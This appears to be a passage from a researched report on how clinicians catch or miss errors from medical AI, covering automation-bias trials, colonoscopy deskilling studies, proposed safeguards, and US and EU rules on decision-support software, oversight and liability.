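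Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

The physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored a mean of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

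The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, because the score averages all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the flawed ones was about 28 points. But some of that difference comes from losing good advice, since the comparison group had GPT-4o's real recommendation for every case and the other group had it for only three. Because no third group worked without AI, the study cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the lost benefit of correct advice.

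In this trial, 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from the AI's errors, even though nobody required them to read its advice. The trial does not show that training is useless, because it included no untrained physicians for comparison.

### Anchoring and time pressure

A doctor can be influenced by an AI's suggestion without fully accepting it. In Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

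A common measure of anchoring on advice is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% and the AI estimates 60%. A final answer of 40% gives the AI's advice a weight of 0, because the pathologist ignored it. A final answer of 50% gives it a weight of 0.5, and 60% gives it a weight of 1. The formula is undefined when the two starting estimates are equal, and it can give values below 0 or above 1, so Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model that treats the final answer as a weighted average of both estimates. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the pathologist's own, and its influence grew under time pressure.

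Weighting two estimates equally is sensible if they are independent and about equally good. The AI did improve the experts' overall performance. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, which would often be too little. Anchoring does harm when the expert gives a bad estimate the same weight as a good one.

The researchers therefore also counted cases in which wrong advice overturned an expert's correct first estimate. The rate was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier research from other medical fields. Some of these reversals might have happened anyway, since people's estimates vary from day to day and every expert did the unaided round first. The 7% is also a much narrower measure than the mammography figures, which count every wrong rating after a wrong suggestion, including mistakes the radiologist would have made alone.

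Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it left the final answers further from the truth. Experts with more experience and those more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Those more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in an AI-assisted answer may simply reflect greater reliance on the AI.

### When an explanation helps

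If doctors follow wrong advice because they cannot see where it came from, an explanation might help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output gave either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Every radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans.

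| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly larger than chance would explain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the AI's errors. Their results support this compared with the list of five, but radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation.

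Much of the benefit could have come from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it right more often. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's answer was correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this removed the cases where the choice of format could matter most.

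The radiologists also showed little sign of using the reasoning to check the diagnosis. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, they agreed with it in 91% of cases with correct reasoning and 94% with incorrect reasoning. If they had been testing each step, faulty reasoning should have made them more doubtful.

The list of five diagnoses seems to have made wrong advice more persuasive. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so a doctor chooses from it and stops considering others. That is plausible, but the AI's first diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases with the list, five with the bare diagnosis and four with step-by-step reasoning. These were not all the same cases, and the rates in the table may include mistakes that the radiologists would have made anyway.

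An explanation is most likely to help when it points to something the doctor can verify independently. If an AI says it diagnosed a benign blood-vessel growth in the liver because the contrast dye fills it from the edges inwards, a radiologist can look for that pattern on the scan. An explanation that merely calls the appearance "typical" gives the radiologist nothing to check, and may only make the answer sound better supported. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that explanations written after a prediction are also approximations, so they can differ from how the model reached its answer. A doctor could find every step of an explanation convincing even if that reasoning played no part in the result.

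### Colonoscopy without the AI

Clinicians who use AI may also lose the skill they need to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether it used the AI, so the same doctors still did some without it.

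The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from about three months before the software arrived and three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. The reason for the examination was not recorded in 37% of cases, so other differences between the patients could remain.

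Workload is a more serious problem. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out to Science Media Centre UK that the centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The second figure also excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived. Busier doctors may search less carefully, whether or not they have used AI.

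Chance may also have contributed to the fall in detection. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more in centres with higher starting rates, which they take as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. But a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), though these were too rare for a precise comparison.

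Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have got used to the software flagging polyps and searched less actively on days without it. That habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it would be just as bad for patients examined on those days.

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. These are the shares of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

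| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their detection rate was not clearly different from their starting rate, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed, but the 95% interval for their odds of detection after removal ran from 24% lower than at the start to 12% higher. The trial therefore cannot rule out a moderate fall in their detection rate, from 28% to about 23%.

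The two studies may also have measured different things. AI mostly helps doctors find small adenomas, and the Norwegian measure excludes anything under 5 millimetres, so it could miss a loss that the Polish one would detect. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, which suggests they had not come to depend on it.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they kept using a tool. They propose randomly assigning some people to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at different times. Comparing, in the same month, doctors who have just lost the AI with doctors who never had it would remove the effects of season and of any general rise in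 workload.

### The argument against relying on vigilance

Critics of human-in-the-loop designs argue that human review gets worse as the AI improves. Mitchell and colleagues trace the argument to Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails. They also argue that reviewers who rarely need to intervene stop paying close enough attention to do so.

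If an AI is wrong in one of every 200 outputs, a clinician who reviews 40 a day would see an error about once a week. Approving everything without reading it would be correct 99.5% of the time, so a clinician going by experience would see little reason to keep checking. In a health system with 200 such clinicians, there would be 40 errors a day, and 20 would get through if the clinicians caught half.

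Review can also introduce errors, because clinicians sometimes reject good advice. Suppose reviewers correct half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly change 2% of its correct answers. For 1,000 outputs, the results would be:

| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The same reviewers improve the weaker AI's results and make the stronger one's worse. An essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, described by Medical Economics, uses this reasoning to argue that AI working alone does better than a human-AI team when the AI is consistently superior to the human. GPT-4 also outscored every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. However, a simple count gives every error the same weight. Review could still be worthwhile if the five errors it corrects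 would have killed patients and the 20 it adds are minor.

The experiments show that doctors miss many AI errors even when errors are common. The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set of cases, in half of the cases for the physicians given flawed advice in Qazi and colleagues' experiment, and in 20% to 35% of the radiology cases. The experiments don't directly test whether doctors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. That claim comes mainly from older research on automation, much of it outside medicine.

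The best evidence for keeping a human reader comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). That rate should have been higher with AI if readers had been overlooking many more cancers because the AI had not marked them. The trial shows that this combination of people and software worked well overall, but not how often the radiologists corrected the AI. It has not measured deaths from breast cancer.

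### Testing the remedies

Defenders of clinician review accept that people miss errors but argue that a hospital can design the work to make this less likely. For example, it can require clinicians to record their own opinion first or check specific evidence before they approve anything. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses like these, but their position paper does not test them. The radiology experiment gives only weak support, because showing participants the AI's reasoning did not make them less likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis than showing them the diagnosis alone. Reviewers may have to check the evidence themselves rather than just read the AI's explanation.

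Warnings about individual answers are better supported. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light for the recommendation's reliability. Three language models from other families supplied these ratings. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

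That is a useful gain from a step that software can automate, but it depends on the other models detecting the error. They may be worse at detecting real errors than ones researchers have planted, especially if all the models were trained on similar material. A false green light could then make a wrong answer more convincing. The trial also combined the general accuracy figure with the case-by-case ratings, so it cannot show which helped.

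Workload limits make sense because the pathologists' mistakes were larger under time pressure. But the mistakes were just as frequent without it, so more time would probably reduce the harm but not prevent the mistakes. None of these experiments followed reviewers through a full shift or compared a long queue with a short one, so they don't provide the evidence a hospital would need to set a limit.

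Regular practice without AI is another common proposal, and Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating staff and preserving their skills. The Polish centres already had something like this. Nearly half of the colonoscopies studied after the software arrived were done without it, yet detection in those examinations still fell. If AI was the cause, working without it every few days was not enough to prevent the decline. Doctors might also need to see their own detection rates with and without AI to notice a fall.

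Selective alerts would reduce the heavy burden that sepsis models place on nurses, and clinicians who get fewer alerts may look at each one more carefully. But the eye-tracking study suggests a drawback, because readers searched less thoroughly when the AI marked nothing. Raising an alert threshold leaves more cases unflagged, including more that should have been flagged. In mammography, where readers rejected false marks fairly well, a lower threshold may be safer. On a hospital ward, where each false alert can mean another visit to a patient, it may be better to keep the threshold as it is and make sure that staff do not take the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is well.

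As with code mapping, a hospital could test how well its own reviewers catch errors by planting known ones. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Counting overrides would not measure this, because a clinician who rejects 5% of an AI's suggestions could be rejecting the wrong 5%. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians.

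The hospital would have to remove each planted error before it could affect a patient. This is easy when time passes between review and action, as in code mapping or the reading of screening scans. It is much harder with sepsis alerts, where a false alarm would take a nurse away from a sick patient. None of the experiments tested whether such audits make reviewers more careful, though the audits would at least make errors less rare. The planted errors should also resemble the ones the AI makes. For mammography, that means including cancers that the AI has left unmarked, since a test with only false marks would measure only the part of the job that readers already do well.

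## What the law asks of records and of clinicians

Lawmakers rely heavily on clinicians to catch AI errors, even though experiments show that clinicians miss many of them. In the United States, software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other things, a clinician can check the basis for its advice. The European Union will require makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it. Some American states require a professional to review AI output in particular situations. Separate laws govern the format of records, but they barely regulate how people fill them in.

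### Four criteria for avoiding device regulation

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US regulator explains how it interprets that exclusion. It revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria come from the statute, and software must meet all four to escape regulation:

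1. *Inputs.* The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. *Information.* It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. *Support.* It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
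4. *Independent review.* It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that advises patients or their families cannot qualify, because the recommendations must go to a professional.

The rule on inputs depends partly on how often someone takes a measurement. The FDA (2026) treats one blood glucose result as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It accepts that the two lie on a continuum, and its examples treat fairly similar software differently. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can stay outside regulation, but software that analyses a series of troponin results over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart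 attack cannot. Nor can software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the EHR to warn of deterioration, which is close to what the systems at Kaiser Permanente and RWJBarnabas do.

### What independent review means

The FDA recommends that developers meet the independent-review criterion by explaining who the software is for, what data it needs and how good those data must be. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any missing or unexpected values. Developers can use other methods if these also let a clinician check the software's recommendation.

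One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the clinician has plenty of time to consider its advice. The program still counts as a device because it does not show which parts of the record it uses or which of them influenced the recommendation. The clinician also cannot find out how the cases were distributed across the sites, and so cannot judge whether the results apply to their own hospital.

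Disclosure does not guarantee that anyone will use the information. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins had little time to study the measurements that their sepsis system marked as important. The statutory criterion depends on what the software is intended to make possible, so a product can meet it even if most of its users never check a recommendation.

In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the independent-review criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the advice. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it believes gets worse in urgent situations. The bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because no alert has prompted them.

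The American law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace article from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer medical experiments offer better evidence. In these experiments, wrong advice misled radiologists and physicians trained in AI, and time pressure increased the AI's influence on pathologists.

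### What changed from 2022

The 2022 guidance required software to offer a list of options, even where only one made sense. Under the new version, the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The device rules still apply, but the agency does not intend to enforce them. For example, a program may now recommend a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

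Law firms describe this change differently. Cooley says it allows software with a single recommendation to count as a non-device, while Covington says the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute and has only chosen not to enforce it. The guidance supports Covington's reading. This matters to hospitals because an agency can withdraw enforcement discretion more easily than Congress can change a definition. The FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

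The other main change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022, the FDA excluded time-critical software under the support criterion, although critics argued that the statute contained no such limit. The FDA now excludes it under the independent-review criterion instead. Covington concludes that the practical result is the same and notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

The agency's examples show roughly where the boundary lies. Enforcement discretion can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It can also cover a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but not one for acute back pain after an injury.

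FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Most of the earlier policy remains, so Covington does not consider the revision a fundamental change. The agency issued it without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

### A reminder, a sepsis alert and a language model

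The criteria give clear answers for a simple reminder and a sepsis alert, but not for a language model that suggests treatments:

| Criterion | Guideline reminder | Sepsis alert | Language model's treatment advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Met | May fail if it analyses frequent vital signs | Met for ordinary text, but not if it analyses a scan or heart tracing |
| Information | Met | May fail for the same reason | Depends on its sources |
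| Support | Met | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnostic output | Met if it offers options; one option may qualify for enforcement discretion |
| Independent review | Met if the clinician can see the guideline and the patient's relevant data | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Uncertain |
| Likely result | Not a device | Device | Uncertain |

The FDA lists reminders about breast screening or a diabetes test as examples of software that can stay outside regulation. Such a reminder can still be wrong if the records are inconsistent. Suppose a patient had the diabetes test last month at another hospital in the same system, and that hospital stored the result under an unmapped local code. The software would prompt the doctor to order the test again. No regulator would have reviewed the software, so the health system would be responsible for finding the error.

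The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional as an example of a medical device. Showing the clinician more evidence would not change this, because the classification is based partly on the urgency of the decision. The FDA has cleared Bayesian Health's software, which is consistent with this position. A health system that uses another sepsis tool should ask the vendor whether the FDA has cleared it and, if not, why the vendor believes it does not need clearance.

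Language models are harder to classify. Covington notes that the guidance does not directly address AI or chatbots for clinicians. The guidance mentions AI only once, listing "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might describe. However, one of its examples is a program that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, using the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. The program qualifies for enforcement discretion provided that a professional reviews, revises and finalises the plan.

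A language model that did the same job from named guidelines would be a good candidate for similar treatment, because it could quote the passage behind each suggestion, list the facts it used from the record and identify any that were missing. A general chatbot would be a weaker candidate. The FDA expects recommendations to come from well-understood and accepted sources, and a chatbot trained on a vast mix of text may not be able to identify its source. Its explanation may also differ from the real basis for its advice.

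Urgency makes the problem worse. The same chatbot could answer a question about long-term blood pressure treatment and, minutes later, one about septic shock. The criteria depend on what the developer intends the software to do, so a developer might state in the instructions that the software is not for emergencies. It is unclear how the FDA would treat a product whose users regularly ignored that exclusion.

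### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

An American developer can avoid device regulation by making advice reviewable, but the EU's AI Act requires systems already regulated as high-risk to allow human oversight. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs outside assessment. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this covers the vast majority of medical AI, including most decision-support software. Some low-risk devices that their makers can certify themselves may be exempt.

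Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article names as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
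- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, hospitals themselves must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This comes close to a legal duty to map records properly, because a hospital that sent glucose results in mmol/L to a model designed for mg/dL would have trouble arguing that its input data were suitable.

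Article 14 is weakest on automation bias. It requires the maker to help overseers stay aware of the problem, but in the Pakistani trial, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice contained errors. A maker could warn about automation bias on every screen without making anyone better at catching mistakes. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital that wants to know what share its own overseers catch has to measure it.

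### When the European rules apply

The high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical AI. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards.

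| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency patient triage systems, which the Act lists separately | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A hospital could therefore install a diagnostic tool in July 2028 and use it for years before the new duties applied, as long as the design did not change significantly. Public hospitals may have to comply by August 2030 if they count as public authorities. It is unclear how much retraining can change a model before the change counts as significant.

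Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. When this duty took effect in February 2025, the Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The European Parliament and Council weakened the requirement in 2026.

Many operational tools may never be classed as high-risk, because the amendment narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as service efficiency or convenience. A program that forecasts free beds would probably be excluded. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health. A tool that starts arranging discharges by itself would be harder to exclude.

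Even the 2028 date may not hold, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to another part of the Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then not apply to medical devices unless the Commission specifically reintroduced those requirements. The July amendment moved only machinery, but the proposal for medical devices is still pending.

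The European Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Testing bodies have a commercial interest in more testing, but their warning about the exemption is relevant to oversight because Article 14 may never apply directly to most medical AI if the reform becomes law in this form. The full Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final text.

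### State laws and the Joint Commission

Some American states regulate the clinician's review more directly than the FDA does. Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect on 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend diagnoses or treatments based on a patient's record. They must tell patients about this use and review every record created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. This makes the practitioner responsible for checking the record, but a signature doesn't show whether they checked it before approving it.

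Since 1 January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has prohibited health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, taking into account the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer also cannot base the decision solely on group data. For example, it could not refuse a patient a fifth day in hospital merely because a model predicts that similar patients leave after four.

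The law mainly affects hospitals through the payment decisions they receive, though an organisation like Kaiser Permanente has to comply as an insurer. The law ensures that a person makes these decisions but cannot ensure that the person thinks independently.

Another California law, Assembly Bill 3030, gives hospitals an incentive to review what AI writes. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Here too, a cursory review could exempt a message from both requirements without making it safer.

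The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety problems, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Unlike the FDA, the Joint Commission deals with how hospitals use AI tools after buying them, including tools that are not medical devices. Because the guidance is voluntary, a hospital does not lose its accreditation solely for ignoring it.

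### Turning the rules into hospital policy

Health systems need a common process because they now use so many AI tools. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of the 1,692 physicians in a 2026 American Medical Association survey used AI at work, up from 38% in 2023. In a separate survey of 120 health systems, half were already running at least three AI applications.

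Jefferson Health in the Philadelphia area set up an AI Center of Excellence in 2022. *On health AI, Jefferson Health moves quickly—but with care* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes the group's two tasks. AI experts examine how a tool works, including the language model behind it. Clinicians, managers and business leaders ask whether the tool solves a real problem and whether Jefferson already owns something that could do the job. The group has evaluated radiology tools, software that drafts notes from conversations with patients, and Epic's tools for summarising charts, replying to patients and coding.

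Jefferson also has a "human-in-the-loop" policy, under which clinicians control the care process and a professional always reviews the AI's work. The policy is clear, but following it requires a lot of reading. The note-writing software had about 1,300 users, who produced 30,000 notes a week, or roughly 23 each. A user who took two minutes to check each note would spend about 45 minutes a week reviewing that tool's work alone. O'Reilly does not report how Jefferson measures the quality of these reviews.

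The policy is also harder to apply to some tools, such as the symptom checkers Jefferson uses to help direct patients to the right level of care. A professional may not see the case until after a patient at home has acted on advice that they do not need the emergency department. A written policy would need to specify which answers go to a nurse first and how quickly the nurse must respond.

An AI tool can go wrong before any clinician reviews its output, as happened at another hospital. Margaret Lozovatsky, a paediatrician who is now the AMA's chief medical information officer, was treating a six-month-old with a common respiratory virus. The baby was doing well and needed only a couple of days of oxygen, but a newly installed AI tool displayed an 85% risk of death. Henry (2025), in *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation*, reports that nobody had tested the tool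 on children and that the hospital had forgotten to limit it to adults.

Lozovatsky knew at once that the score was wrong, so in one sense human oversight worked. But a score of 85% for a baby who is doing well is an easy error to notice. If the tool had shown 4% when the true risk was 0.4%, a doctor might have believed it and ordered unnecessary tests. If it had given a very sick baby a low score, the doctor might have been wrongly reassured. A rule that hid the score for anyone under 18 would have prevented all three errors without relying on anyone's judgement.

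The AMA's governance toolkit is meant to catch such problems earlier. It starts with an intake form that records the sponsor, the problem to be solved and an assessment of the vendor, including its data sources and whether the tool works with existing systems. If the proposal looks promising, the hospital evaluates the tool in real clinical conditions and reviews its legal and safety risks. In a system with several hospitals, one approval should not automatically cover every site. The form could list the hospitals and age groups on which the vendor has tested the tool, and the health system could switch the tool off for all others until local validation is complete.

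### What record-format laws make uniform

American law standardises records mainly by regulating EHR software. To obtain federal certification, a product must support the United States Core Data for Interoperability, a list of basic data such as medicines, allergies and laboratory results. It must also let other programs request these data through a standard FHIR interface. A 2024 federal rule made version 3 of the list the baseline from 1 January 2026.

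These rules make it easier for a hospital to obtain a patient's records from elsewhere. They do not standardise how clinicians record data or ensure that each hospital maps its local codes correctly. A certified EHR can send a potassium result in the correct format even if someone at the hospital has given it the code for sodium.

The 2024 rule also required certified EHRs that supply predictive tools to give users access, from 1 January 2025, to 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its intended use, its training data and how well it performed in testing. A health system could use this information to see that a tool had never been tested on children, but someone would still have to read it and restrict the tool's use accordingly.

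In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce its certification rules. A health system should therefore not depend on the federal rule for this information. It can require disclosure in its contracts, which would also cover tools from vendors that do not sell certified EHRs.

The European Health Data Space regulation, which took effect in March 2025, will require EHR systems sold in the EU to exchange priority records in a common European format and log who has accessed them. As adopted, it applies these requirements to patient summaries and electronic prescriptions from March 2029, and to medical images, laboratory results and discharge reports from March 2031. It also creates a process for researchers and developers to apply to use health data, including for training and testing AI.

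With a common European format, projects like EuCanImage would have less conversion work to do. Each hospital would still have to map its local codes and decide what staff should record, including which moment counts as the discharge.

### Who is liable when the advice is wrong

American malpractice law generally judges clinicians by the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done in the same situation. That standard still applies when an AI makes a recommendation. A doctor who follows an AI's advice to prescribe the usual dose of an appropriate drug has probably not been negligent if the patient has an unforeseeable reaction. If the AI recommends ten times the usual dose and the doctor prescribes it, the doctor probably has been negligent, because a competent colleague would have noticed the error.

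The risk in overriding the AI is different, because the advice may turn out to be right. Rejecting wrong advice normally causes no injury for which a patient could sue. If the advice was right but unusual, a doctor who gave the accepted treatment instead has a good defence. But if the AI recommended blood cultures for a patient with obvious signs of sepsis, the doctor would have had to order them even without an alert.

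This gives doctors a reason to follow AI when it agrees with normal practice and ignore it when it does not, even if the unusual advice is better. That could change as the tools become more common. If most competent doctors check a sepsis alert within an hour, a court may come to expect it. The logs used to measure oversight could then also become evidence, and an injured patient's lawyer would ask why nobody answered an alert. Doctors who override the AI for a good reason can protect themselves by briefly recording that reason.

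The hospital is also usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can itself be negligent in choosing, installing or maintaining a tool. If a doctor had harmed the six-month-old by acting on the mortality score, the hospital would have had to explain why it displayed the score. A hospital could face a similar question about understaffing if it required one nurse to review more alerts than anyone could reasonably check.

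A developer's liability depends largely on the type of product and how it reached the market. Developers of software that is unregulated because it meets the FDA's independent-review criterion can argue that clinicians were never meant to rely primarily on its advice. Regulation does not always protect developers from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed lawsuits under state law over a device that the FDA had cleared because it was similar to an existing one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked many such claims over devices that had gone through the stricter approval process.

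The AI Act does not settle how to divide responsibility either. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) asks whether the clinician should answer for accepting advice without enough scrutiny, the developer for an overconfident model, or the institution for inadequate safeguards. Gitau is an AI researcher, not a lawyer, but correctly points out that the Act's monitoring and traceability requirements do not determine who is responsible. These requirements could still help a court find out what happened.

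Europe's new Product Liability Directive will make some claims against developers easier. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it. An injured patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, may presume a defect or a causal link. National law will still govern negligence claims against doctors.

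The directive could also affect hospitals that adapt AI to their own patients. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service can take on the manufacturer's liability. Adjusting a model with the vendor's own tuning tools may not count as substantial modification, but retraining it independently would put the hospital at greater risk. Before a hospital retrains a model, it should agree in writing with the vendor who will test the new version and how to divide the cost if it harms someone. Their agreement cannot take away the patient's right to compensation.
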